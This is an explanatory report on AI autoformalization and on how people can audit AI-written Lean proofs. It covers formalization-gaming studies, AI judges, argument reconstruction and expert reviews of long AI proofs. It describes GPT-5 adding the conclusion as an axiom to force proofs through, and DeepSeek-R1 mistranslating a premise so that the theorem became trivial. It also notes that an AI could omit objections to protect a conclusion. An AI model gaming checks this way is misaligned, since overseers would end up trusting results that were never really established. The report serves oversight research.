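Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, investigated whether models exploit the kernel's inability to check a formal translation against the English. They define *formalization gaming* as an unfaithful translation that allows a proof to pass when a faithful translation would not have. This definition depends on the result, not on what the model intended.

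The study tested GPT-5 (the August 2025 version) and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 short logic problems, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. For each one, the model had to say whether the conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. Each model attempted every problem three times under each set of instructions, with up to three tries at getting its Lean file accepted.

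In the one-pass experiments, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof together. In some runs, it could choose its answer. In others, Kim and colleagues told it which answer to prove, once "true" and once "false", and allowed it to report failure. A last variant added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough and removed the worked example of an honest failure.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in one pass. Between 87% and 99% of the one-pass files compiled, but this is weak evidence against gaming because a file containing only axioms also compiles. Both models usually reported failure when told to prove a wrong answer, which is better evidence. When they could choose the answer, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were correct.

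They also had Claude Opus 4.5 judge 124 wrong answers, and it classified the translations behind 95 of them as faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation cannot reach a wrong answer, so either the answer key is wrong, the English is ambiguous, the problem's own premises are contradictory, or the judge missed a mistranslation. All four happened in the study. With the hint, the judge found 17 unfaithful translations among 49 wrong answers, compared with 12 among 75 without it. The hint may have had some effect, though the numbers are small.

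Asking models to prove both a conclusion and its denial helped find errors in the problems themselves. If a model proves both, it has used different translations or the premises are inconsistent. In one FOLIO story, James works in the lab, but according to a later premise he neither works in the lab nor has a part-time job. Kim and colleagues found seven problems with contradictory premises and one with a wrong label. After they set these aside, no model proved both answers for more than four FOLIO problems under any set of instructions.

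### Axioms added after the translation

Kim and colleagues then split the work into two stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In the second, it received this file and the English text, with instructions to replace only the placeholder. This might make cheating harder, because the model finishes the translation before it starts searching for a proof.

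GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of its 909 second-stage runs. Kim and colleagues excluded two of these because the problems were faulty, and had the judge sort the rest:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
| An axiom that contradicts the others | 12 |
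| Other unfaithful changes | 2 |
| Changes the judge considered faithful | 2 |

GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. On 73 of the 88 problems involved, it added an axiom in some runs but not in others, and the runs with additions took more tries. The set-up probably encouraged this, because the instructions required a complete proof even where none existed, and the model could not go back and correct its own translation.

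DeepSeek-R1 changed the axioms only twice. It made most of its errors in the first stage, by mistranslating premises, so the second stage added nothing. In the two-stage runs, 70% to 91% of the definite answers were correct, a lower share than when the models did everything in one pass with a free choice of answer.

### Case 177

Problem 177 in FOLIO includes the premise "The United States won the most medals in Tokyo." The conclusion is "The United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games." The premise as written mentions a place and the conclusion an event, so a proof needs something to connect them. With the connection written out, the argument is:

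```
example (Country Place Event : Type)
    (WonIn : Country → Place → Prop)
    (WonAt : Country → Event → Prop)
    (HeldIn : Event → Place → Prop)
    (us : Country) (tokyo : Place) (games : Event)
    (held : HeldIn games tokyo)
    (medals : WonIn us tokyo)
    (bridge : ∀ c e p, HeldIn e p → WonIn c p → WonAt c e) :
    WonAt us games := bridge us games tokyo held medals
```

Neither model wrote `bridge`. In the notation above, they did this instead:

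| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the premise | `WonIn us tokyo` | `WonAt us games` |
| Translation of the conclusion | `WonAt us games` | `WonAt us games` |
| Axiom added in the second stage | `WonAt us games` | None |
| Answer reported | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5 kept the distinction between place and event. When it could not finish the proof, it added the conclusion as an axiom, then reported "uncertain" and acknowledged that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 removed the distinction when it translated the premise, even though it had written in its recorded reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The answer key lists "true", so only DeepSeek-R1 got the mark. The AI judge did not notice that DeepSeek-R1 had changed the premise.

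A charitable interpreter might well choose DeepSeek-R1's translation, because in conversation "won the most medals in Tokyo" would mean the Tokyo games. But the translation also assumes that the Tokyo games were the last ones, and an auditor who sees only the formal premise can't tell that the argument relied on this assumption.

Adding the missing connection, `bridge`, is the obvious repair and makes the argument valid, but `bridge` is false unless someone restricts it to the recent games. Tokyo also hosted the 1964 games, where the Soviet Union won more medals than the United States. As a general rule, `bridge` would imply that the Americans came first there too.

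### Which errors a program can catch

Comparing the axioms before and after the proof search would expose every axiom that GPT-5 added. The Lean manual's comparator tool already does this. A comparison can't find anything that was wrong in the original translation. Some of those errors are open to other tests:

| Error | Does comparing the lists reveal it? | What else might |
|---|---|---|
| An axiom added during the proof search | Yes | The dependency list |
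| A premise translated as the conclusion | No | Testing whether one premise is enough for the proof |
| Contradictory axioms | No | Asking a prover to derive a contradiction |
| "Some" translated as "every" | No | Translating again and comparing the results |
| "Designed by Max" translated as "adored by Max" | No | Reading the translation |

Going by this table, a very simple test would have flagged DeepSeek-R1's translation in Case 177, because the conclusion is identical to one of the axioms. The AI judge and the comparison of lists that Kim and colleagues relied on both missed this. Rushby's tests for begging the question would also have flagged it, and a person would then have had to decide whether the English premise means the same as the conclusion.

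Translating a sentence several times is useful because a model's translations often vary between runs. One model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with "some" in one run and "every" in another. An auditor can check the sentences where runs disagree, but agreement is only weak evidence that a translation is correct, since a model may make the same mistake each time. In the real case behind the last row of the table, DeepSeek-R1 treated a design *by* Max as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the error.

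*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how well automatic filtering can work on questions known to have exactly one right answer. The program translates each question several times, discards every translation under which no option or more than one option is correct, and takes a vote among the rest. With GPT-4, it answered 78% of a set of law school admission questions correctly, compared with 53% for the best earlier translation method using the same model.

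The filter relies on each exam question having exactly one correct option, and philosophical arguments offer no similar guarantee. A filter that discards contradictory translations would have rejected a faithful translation of Gödel's 1970 manuscript, because the manuscript itself was contradictory.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) replaces the AI judge with a fixed procedure. It checks the model's formula against a representation of the English sentence's structure that leaves open the scope of words such as "every" and "not". This allows both readings of "Every philosopher admires a book": that they all admire the same book, or that each admires a possibly different one. The procedure avoids relying on a second model, but somebody still has to decide which reading the author meant.

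### A human audit of translations into Lean

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) provides a detailed comparison with human judgment for mathematics, where a shared library already defines most of the terms. Eight AI systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation passed if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10.

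Every system produced translations that compiled but failed this test. The gap between the two rates was widest for an agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search the library and read Lean's error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed for only 57.7%. Three people then reviewed its 67 rejected translations without knowing the judges' grades, and a majority judged 54 of them unfaithful.

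One of these shows how small the difference can be. The textbook states that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses, taking for granted that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Lean's library defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translation's conditions but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and the three people gave it 10, 5 and 2.

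The error messages accounted for much of the agent's success, and also for many of the translations that compiled but failed. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 passed. With error messages alone, 203 compiled and 127 passed, so the number that compiled but failed rose from 9 to 76. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 on a logic textbook, found less benefit. On one task, repeated attempts with feedback raised the share of translations that compiled but not the share with the right meaning.

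Error messages are especially dangerous when the original text contains a mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs step by step. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean could not accept the step as written, so the system corrected it, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning. This kind of error is especially serious for oversight, because an auditor who received only the translation would have concluded that the step was fine.

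Newer models do much better. Zhang and colleagues later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-5.2 as the only judge. Without tools, their translations compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements, and the judge accepted 83% for each model, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only four to the translator. Most of the rest were mistakes by the judge, and some of the textbook statements were faulty or ambiguous.

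These figures show that an old judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Suppose a judge misjudges 10% of faithful translations and 10% of unfaithful ones. If 300 translations in 1,000 are unfaithful, the judge rejects 270 of them along with 70 faithful ones, so most rejections are correct. If only 10 are unfaithful, it rejects 9 of them and 99 faithful ones. An auditor following up the rejections would then waste most of the effort, and might start to ignore them. The figures don't give the new models' true error rate, because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

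### Supplying the unstated premises

The problems in FOLIO list their premises. Ordinary arguments leave many unstated, so a model has to reconstruct the argument before anyone can check it. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built an engine for this called GAAR, which they ran mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works in a loop:

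1. The model looks for fallacies in the text, then writes out the stated and unstated premises and the conclusion.
2. It translates them into first-order logic, and a solver checks whether the conclusion follows.
3. The solver removes premises that no proof of the conclusion uses.
4. The model translates the formulas back into English.
5. A judge, also a model, compares the result with the original text. It checks whether the premises are accurate, whether any are missing and whether any are unnecessary.

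If a check fails, the model tries again using the criticism. The engine skips the validity check for arguments with a formal fallacy, since a faithful reconstruction of them should be invalid. The engine reconstructed 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, newspapers, earlier research and AI models. The reconstructions have about eight premises on average, and about 41% of the premises were unstated in the original arguments.

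Every reconstruction from GAAR was valid, compared with 81% from GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting and 61% from Claude Sonnet 4.5, when those models were simply given instructions. But perfect validity is easy to achieve here, because the engine may add the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true" when an argument is not deductive. As with Lowe and Gewirth, such a premise makes any argument valid.

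The extra premise can still be useful. In the argument "this drug helped every patient in the trial, so it will help the next one," adding the connecting premise puts all the uncertainty in one sentence that a reader can examine. But it also makes a reasonable inference look like a proof from a doubtful premise, since a trial never guarantees what happens to the next patient.

GAAR's advantage in faithfulness was much smaller. The judge picked GPT-5.2's reconstructions in 48.8% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that ran the engine, though its choices matched people's in 89.5% of such comparisons in a separate check.

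The step that removes unused premises could also hide a fault. In the 2011 translation of Anselm's argument, the premises that Prover9 did not use were a clue to the mistake, and an engine that deleted them would have removed that clue. An auditor should ask for the discarded premises as well as the final list.

Model translations can also add content. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, they introduced permissions and obligations that the legal text did not contain. Solvers given the translated premises were stricter than models reading the text, often because a conclusion did not follow without a connecting assumption that was absent. A list of the absent assumptions may be more informative to an auditor than a verdict that the argument is valid.

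*ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier version of the same kind of engine to reviewers' criticisms of AI research papers. Using Claude Sonnet 3.7, the engine turned each supported criticism into a valid argument, and people rated the reconstructions 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness on average. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours on the project and rated 1,748 premises for truth. They judged 15.2% of the criticisms to be mistaken or based on a false premise.

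Eight leading models of the time then rated the same material. Their agreement with the students was moderate, at 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher when the models rated each premise separately than when they rated a whole criticism at once. One reason is that a criticism often mixes true and false premises, and a rater who gives it a single score has to weigh them without showing how. Reconstruction therefore made the disagreement easier to locate, but the solver could not determine who was right.

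Models have been tested less on moral arguments. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethical theories and asked models to recover either the premises or the conclusion. Twelve models scored between 0.39 (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.51 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), where 1 means finding all the reference claims and adding no others.

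Much of the shortfall came from the format. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to list raised its score on that task from 0.51 to 0.66. The models also recovered conclusions about as well, and sometimes better, when Kierans and colleagues removed the source text, evidently because they already knew the arguments. This knowledge would help with a famous argument, but a model might also replace an author's unusual version with the familiar one, and an auditor would notice only by comparing the model's version with the text.

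### A debate that stays open

All these systems treat an argument as a finished list of premises. In a real dispute, people raise and answer objections, so a conclusion may lose its support and then regain it. A kernel does not allow for this, because a theorem that follows from some axioms still follows when one adds more. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) introduces Lara, a language designed to represent such exchanges.

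An author writes down claims, the arguments for them, and objections. An objection can deny a premise, support a contrary conclusion, or challenge the step between them. The program first accepts every argument that nobody has attacked, and marks whatever those arguments attack as defeated. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all defeated, and continues until nothing changes. A claim ends up with one of four labels:

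- *Justified*: at least one complete argument for it survives.
- *Defeated*: it has complete arguments, but all of them have lost.
- *Contested*: no argument for it has won, and at least one remains undecided.
- *Gap*: nobody has supplied a complete argument.

He and Liu used Lara to encode a small debate in the philosophy of mathematics, with no measurements among its premises. It contains three exchanges:

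| Position | Objections and replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mathematical objects exist, because science cannot do without them | One objection denies that science needs them, and another challenges the inference | The argument is defeated |
| Each number is a particular set | A rival account identifies numbers by their roles in a structure, and each account attacks the other | Contested |
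| Mathematics can be useful without being literally true | An objection challenges the inference, and a reply holds that consistency is enough for the uses in question | Justified |

Lara doesn't choose between the two accounts of what numbers are. In the last exchange, the reply defeats the objection and so restores the original argument. When He and Liu deleted the reply's attack on the objection, the claim changed from justified to defeated.

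The labels depend entirely on what somebody has entered in the file. The claim about usefulness is labeled justified because the file contains no answer to the reply. If a philosopher added an answer and the policy permitted that kind of attack, the claim would lose its support, however weak the answer was. An AI system that wrote its own file could protect a conclusion by leaving out the best objection. He and Liu acknowledge that the program does not settle the philosophical question, and that nobody has reviewed whether the formal claims match the prose.

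Even so, an auditor could use the labels "gap" and "contested" to distinguish a missing argument from a disputed one. He and Liu also encoded 60 claims from research records, of which nine came out as justified, three as defeated and 48 as gaps. Many of those gaps may reflect the encoding or Lara's strict requirements rather than the research, because a single machine pass produced the encodings and people have not yet reviewed them.

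### New proofs in moral philosophy

Models can also write new philosophical arguments. Impossibility proofs are good candidates because their structure is mathematical even when their subject is not. For example, Gustaf Arrhenius proved one in 2000 about population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. He showed that every theory of the kind he considered has at least one counterintuitive consequence. Such a proof shows that readers must give up at least one belief they find plausible, but it doesn't show which one.

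In one informal trial, an experimenter asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in three separate sessions, with some guidance on the topic each time. Nobody recorded which version of Claude it was. The results were:

- Uncertainty about which moral theory is right does not provide an escape from Arrhenius's result.
- A view that values both total welfare and relief of the most serious individual complaints either ranks outcomes inconsistently or reduces to a single scale.
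- Five reasonable-looking rules for the behaviour of an AI agent cannot all hold.

The experimenter had not checked the proofs carefully, and found only the first somewhat interesting. A critic considered even that one fairly obvious. Arrhenius's theorem covers every complete and consistent ranking of populations. If somebody who is unsure about morality combines several theories into one such ranking, the theorem covers the combined ranking too. In Lean the argument is a single step:

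```
example (Ranking Uncertainty : Type) (Acceptable : Ranking → Prop)
    (arrhenius : ∀ r, ¬ Acceptable r)
    (combine : Uncertainty → Ranking) :
    ∀ u, ¬ Acceptable (combine u) := fun u => arrhenius (combine u)
```

Claude had presented the result with an extra axiom, Agreement, that the proof never used. Claude first remarked that the axiom played almost no role, then defended it, then conceded that the impossibility holds without it. The critic also found an axiom whose formal statement contained "e.g." The same axiom was limited to populations that differ by "at most some fixed bounded amount", which seems to be true of any two populations.

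Formalization would have exposed several of these faults. The dependency list would have omitted Agreement, and Lean cannot express "e.g.", so Claude would have had to decide what the axiom covered. In the second proof, the conclusion followed from a definition alone, without the part about total welfare, which a dependency list could also have shown. The third proof was a special case of a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. A reader can't learn that from the proof and has to know the literature or search it.

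Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* discusses a way to choose AI systems for questions whose answers nobody can check. Researchers find out which methods work best on checkable questions, then use those methods on the others. Formal proofs would supply many checkable questions, but they would mostly test whether a system reasons correctly from given axioms. A system could do that well and still choose axioms that are trivial or that nobody accepts.

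Björn Lindheim's Claude agents had an advantage when they worked on Benzmüller's open questions, because Benzmüller had already stated them exactly and explained why the answers mattered. In the moral philosophy trial, Claude had to find a question worth asking as well as prove the answer, and its readers were disappointed mainly with the question it chose.

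## AI proofs in mathematics: what was left for people to check

Mathematics has many open problems that experts stated exactly long ago, so an AI system can work on one without first finding a question worth asking. In 2026, AI systems solved several of these problems and produced Lean proofs far too long for anyone to read. These results are the best evidence that people can audit a long argument by checking only the statement it proves.

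### Miranda's proposal

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends this division of labour as a form of scalable oversight, meaning a way for people to supervise AI work that is too long or difficult to check directly. Miranda's colleagues had worried that models write faster than anyone can read, so people skim the output and trust it. He answers that nobody has to read the whole proof. His example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The proof takes hundreds of pages, but the statement takes one line. Once both are in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem.

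Miranda admits that this still requires a person to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and he considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, carries a similar warning that people still need to verify its formal statements.

Even Fermat's theorem is easy to misstate. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a one-line version that looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean can prove that such a version is false:

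```
example : ¬ ∀ a b c n : Nat, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n :=
  fun h => h 0 0 0 3 (Nat.le_refl 3) rfl
```

This mistake would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any proof of the false version. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the author excludes zero but writes n > 3 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement is true and the kernel will accept a proof of it, but the theorem no longer covers cubes.

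Some statements also depend on many definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to the Xena blog, the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, and thought the strongest evidence that they were correct was the success of Axiom's proof. This is good evidence because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably make the theorem false. But it depends on mathematicians' earlier confidence in the theorem, and a successful proof would not expose a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

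### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theories describe forces between elementary particles, including the strong nuclear force. Physicists have long calculated with quantum versions of them, without a proof that such a theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four-dimensional spacetime. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* describes the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI proved the existence part for the theory without matter particles. The other part, about the mass of the lightest particle, remained open.

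OpenAI gave its material to five experts: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. In *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, Lausson (2026) reports that they planned to publish the Lean version first and 1,147 further pages later. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in a series of statements, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formalization matched the informal treatment.

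They had finished by 25 November. Douglas and colleagues wrote then that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the object it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them.

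A simpler result shows how a theorem can fall short in this way. *Formalization of QFT* presents a Lean proof that the free field in four dimensions satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a standard list of conditions for a quantum field theory. The free field is therefore enough to prove that some four-dimensional theory satisfies the axioms, but its particles never affect one another, so that theorem would tell physicists nothing about the strong force. The claim about Yang–Mills theory depends on the further conditions that distinguish it from other field theories, and an auditor has to know the physics to judge whether those conditions are strong enough.

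Lean's physics library offered little help. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) remarks that the library did not yet define a quantum field theory. People who check a theorem about whole numbers can rely on definitions many others have used and examined, but the committee had to examine the definitions itself. Miranda's method let five people reach a verdict without having to confirm every inference, but they were leading experts, and one had co-written the description of the problem.

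The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. No test in Lean would have shown this, because a dependency list includes only the axioms a proof uses, not the sources of its ideas. Douglas and colleagues concluded that a short, fixed delay before publication is valuable because it lets a result appear with an account of what it establishes. But they thought physicists as a whole should decide on such a policy, so they released the rest of OpenAI's material immediately, marked as unassessed.

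### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of calculating a number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the *determinant* is ad − bc and the *permanent* is ad + bc. For a larger table, both use every product that can be formed by taking one entry from each row and no two from the same column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half.

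An algebraic circuit computes such a number by additions and multiplications, starting from the table's entries and constants. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the determinant of an n × n table has circuits whose size is polynomial in n, meaning at most about nᵏ for some fixed k. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such circuits. Anthropic proved that a circuit for the permanent needs at least about exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds any polynomial, because nᵏ is exp(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) outgrows any fixed multiple of log n. OpenAI's bound has exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3, which is also enough to exceed any polynomial.

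Anthropic's version consists of a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's Lean code runs to about 440,000 lines, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The theorem itself can be stated in one sentence: for every k, there are tables whose permanent no circuit of size nᵏ can compute. The auditor has to check how the code defines the permanent, a circuit, and a circuit's size, and which number systems the theorem covers.

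The definition of a circuit is easy to get wrong. Suppose an author wrote:

```
inductive Circuit (K : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | const (c : K)
  | entry (i j : Fin n)
  | add (a b : Circuit K n)
  | mul (a b : Circuit K n)
```

This definition looks like a faithful translation, but it doesn't let a circuit reuse an intermediate result. It defines a circuit as a constant, an entry of the table, or the sum or product of two circuits, so each use of a result requires a fresh copy. Computing x⁸ therefore takes seven multiplications, while a real circuit needs only three because it can square x, then square the result twice more. Proving that the permanent needs large circuits in this sense would be a weaker result, because allowing reuse could make the circuits much smaller.

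An auditor could test the definition by asking for a Lean proof that the *determinant* has small circuits under it. An author who had written the version above would struggle to provide one, because the standard small circuits for the determinant reuse many intermediate results. An auditor could also compare the two companies' definitions by asking for a proof that anything with a circuit of a given size under one definition has a circuit of roughly that size under the other. Proving that the two final theorems are equivalent would not help, since any two proved statements are equivalent.

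The conjecture about the permanent also depends on the field, a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. In fields where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and the conjecture is false. Aaronson reports that the lower bounds cover all other fields. Anthropic's paper is titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field", so an auditor should expect it to use a polynomial other than the permanent where 1 + 1 = 0.

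When Anthropic released the proof, its repository included a statement that no human mathematician had checked it. Aaronson still treats the result as proved, and writes that the Lean versions certify it well beyond what a journal normally requires. He also predicts that people who deny AI's abilities will seize on unused Lean code or slight differences between the Lean and the prose. A difference in the proof doesn't affect the theorem, since any proof the kernel accepts is sufficient, but a difference in the statement or a definition can be serious, as the circuit example shows. The auditor therefore has to find out which part differs.

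### Checks on a finished proof

Before studying the statement, an auditor needs to know that the kernel accepts the proof. For very long proofs, this takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes the Xena blog to look at the company's 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

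The auditor also has to look for `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Searching the text for this word is a start, but the gap may be in an imported file. Lean's command `#print axioms`, which produces the dependency list, is more reliable. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* explains that Lean turns `sorry` into a term of its own, `sorryAx`, which the command reports. For a complete proof in ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most three standard axioms, which *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) found for all its main results:

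- `propext`: two statements are equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice`: one can select an object from any collection known to have one.
- `Quot.sound`: one can treat objects that are equivalent in a chosen respect as equal.

The kernel itself may contain a fault, and Lean's developers published an account of one in August 2026. Comparator, the tool described earlier, can therefore run a second kernel called Nanoda. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) used Comparator with Nanoda. The second kernel is optional, according to the documentation on Reservoir, so an auditor should ask whether the author switched it on.

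A theorem can pass all these tests and still assume most of what a reader expected it to prove. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) includes a partial Lean version whose theorems take 16 or 17 results from earlier papers as hypotheses, so the dependency list does not show them. The code also contains about 500 definitions, and the paper estimates that 40 to 50 of them would take significant work to check. GPT-6 Astra had reviewed a sample of 50 and picked seven for deep review, a proportion that would suggest about 70 of the 500.

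The theorem stated in Lean may not be the paper's main theorem. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena found about 38 whose Lean code does not state the main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file states only a corollary. OpenAI had prepared that file for comparator, so a proof could pass every comparator test without establishing the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

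The same collection also shows why formal checking is useful. OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean version. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's list of the results, notes that the repository had included a warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

### Tanswell and Berg's objection

Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, argue that proofs written by language models can never give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. One reason is that nobody can be confident a model has learned the same concepts as human mathematicians. Having people check the proofs doesn't help, they argue, because a model's proof is harder to check than a person's. They call this the "reverse centaur" argument,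 because a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and here the person assists the machine. They also argue that translating the proof into a formal language cannot supply the missing justification.

The reverse centaur argument is persuasive about proofs in prose. Tanswell and Berg point out that models write fluently and plausibly whether or not what they write is true. A weak human proof is often vague where the author was unsure, so the reader knows where to look. A model's proof may lack this sign. The argument is much weaker for a Lean proof, because the kernel checks the steps and fluent prose does not affect that check.

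The worry about concepts applies to the theorem's statement, and the Yang–Mills case partly confirms it. The first formal theorem did not capture what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, but the committee noticed, and its stronger tests gave physicists a new reason to accept the result. The VP ≠ VNP statement uses more elementary definitions, so a complexity theorist should be able to check it much more easily. In both cases people have far less to check than they would with a human proof of the same length.

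Tanswell and Berg could reply that this is only ordinary justification, like the word of a trustworthy expert, and that mathematics requires more. One requirement they discuss is that a proof be *surveyable*, meaning that one person can grasp and verify it as a whole. Nobody can survey 440,000 lines of Lean. But they acknowledge that the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups isn't surveyable either, and mathematicians broadly accept it. Surveyability matters for understanding why a theorem is true, but an auditor can decide whether to rely on the theorem without it.

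A mathematician who wants to understand a proof will turn to the prose, and the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the prose is right. OpenAI, for example, published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the prose proof. The theorem may therefore be true while its published explanation is wrong.

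Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore translate every such text faithfully, though experts can still agree on what a particular theorem means.

### Shared axioms and disputed axioms

The Yang–Mills committee could compare OpenAI's definitions with ones that were already standard in physics and mathematics. Most mathematicians also accept the three axioms on Lean's usual list, so they can read it in seconds. The list for Gödel's argument includes the claim that necessary existence is positive, which is one of the things philosophers disagree about. Philosophers also have no standard definition of "positive", and Gödel's own notes vary.

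A successful proof is also weaker evidence in philosophy than in mathematics that the translation is right. Axiom's proof supported its definitions only because mathematicians already believed the theorem. People who disagree about whether God exists can't use a proof of God's existence as evidence for its definitions. In 2011, Prover9's surprisingly short proof was a sign that the translation was wrong.

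The kernel also saves people less work in metaphysics than in mathematics. For VP ≠ VNP, it checked tens of thousands of lines and left people a short statement and a handful of definitions to check. The proof in Benzmüller's simplified version of Gödel's argument is only a few lines long, and a careful reader could check it by hand. All the difficulty is in the argument's three premises. Miranda suggests that a rich enough formal language could express most of what people care about, even love. If so, people who disagree about love could each write their own axioms, and Lean would accept valid proofs from all of them.

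## How much confidence a long valid argument can carry

A reader who accepts a machine-checked proof still has to decide how strongly to believe its conclusion. Hardly any premise in philosophy is certain, and small doubts about many premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. A theorem that the philosopher Ernest Adams used in his work on logic and probability gives an upper bound on that doubt.

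### Adams's theorem

Let the *uncertainty* of a claim, u, be the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 95% then has an uncertainty of 5%. If the premises A₁, …, Aₙ entail the conclusion C, then:

- u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The argument is valid, so whenever C is false, at least one premise is false.
2. The probability that C is false is therefore no greater than the probability that at least one premise is false.
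3. The probability that at least one premise is false is no greater than the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the sum counts every such case at least once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966. Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) illustrates the result with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. If both matches lie lengthwise in the box, they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two premises have probabilities of 90% and 80%, the probability that both are true is at least 70%.

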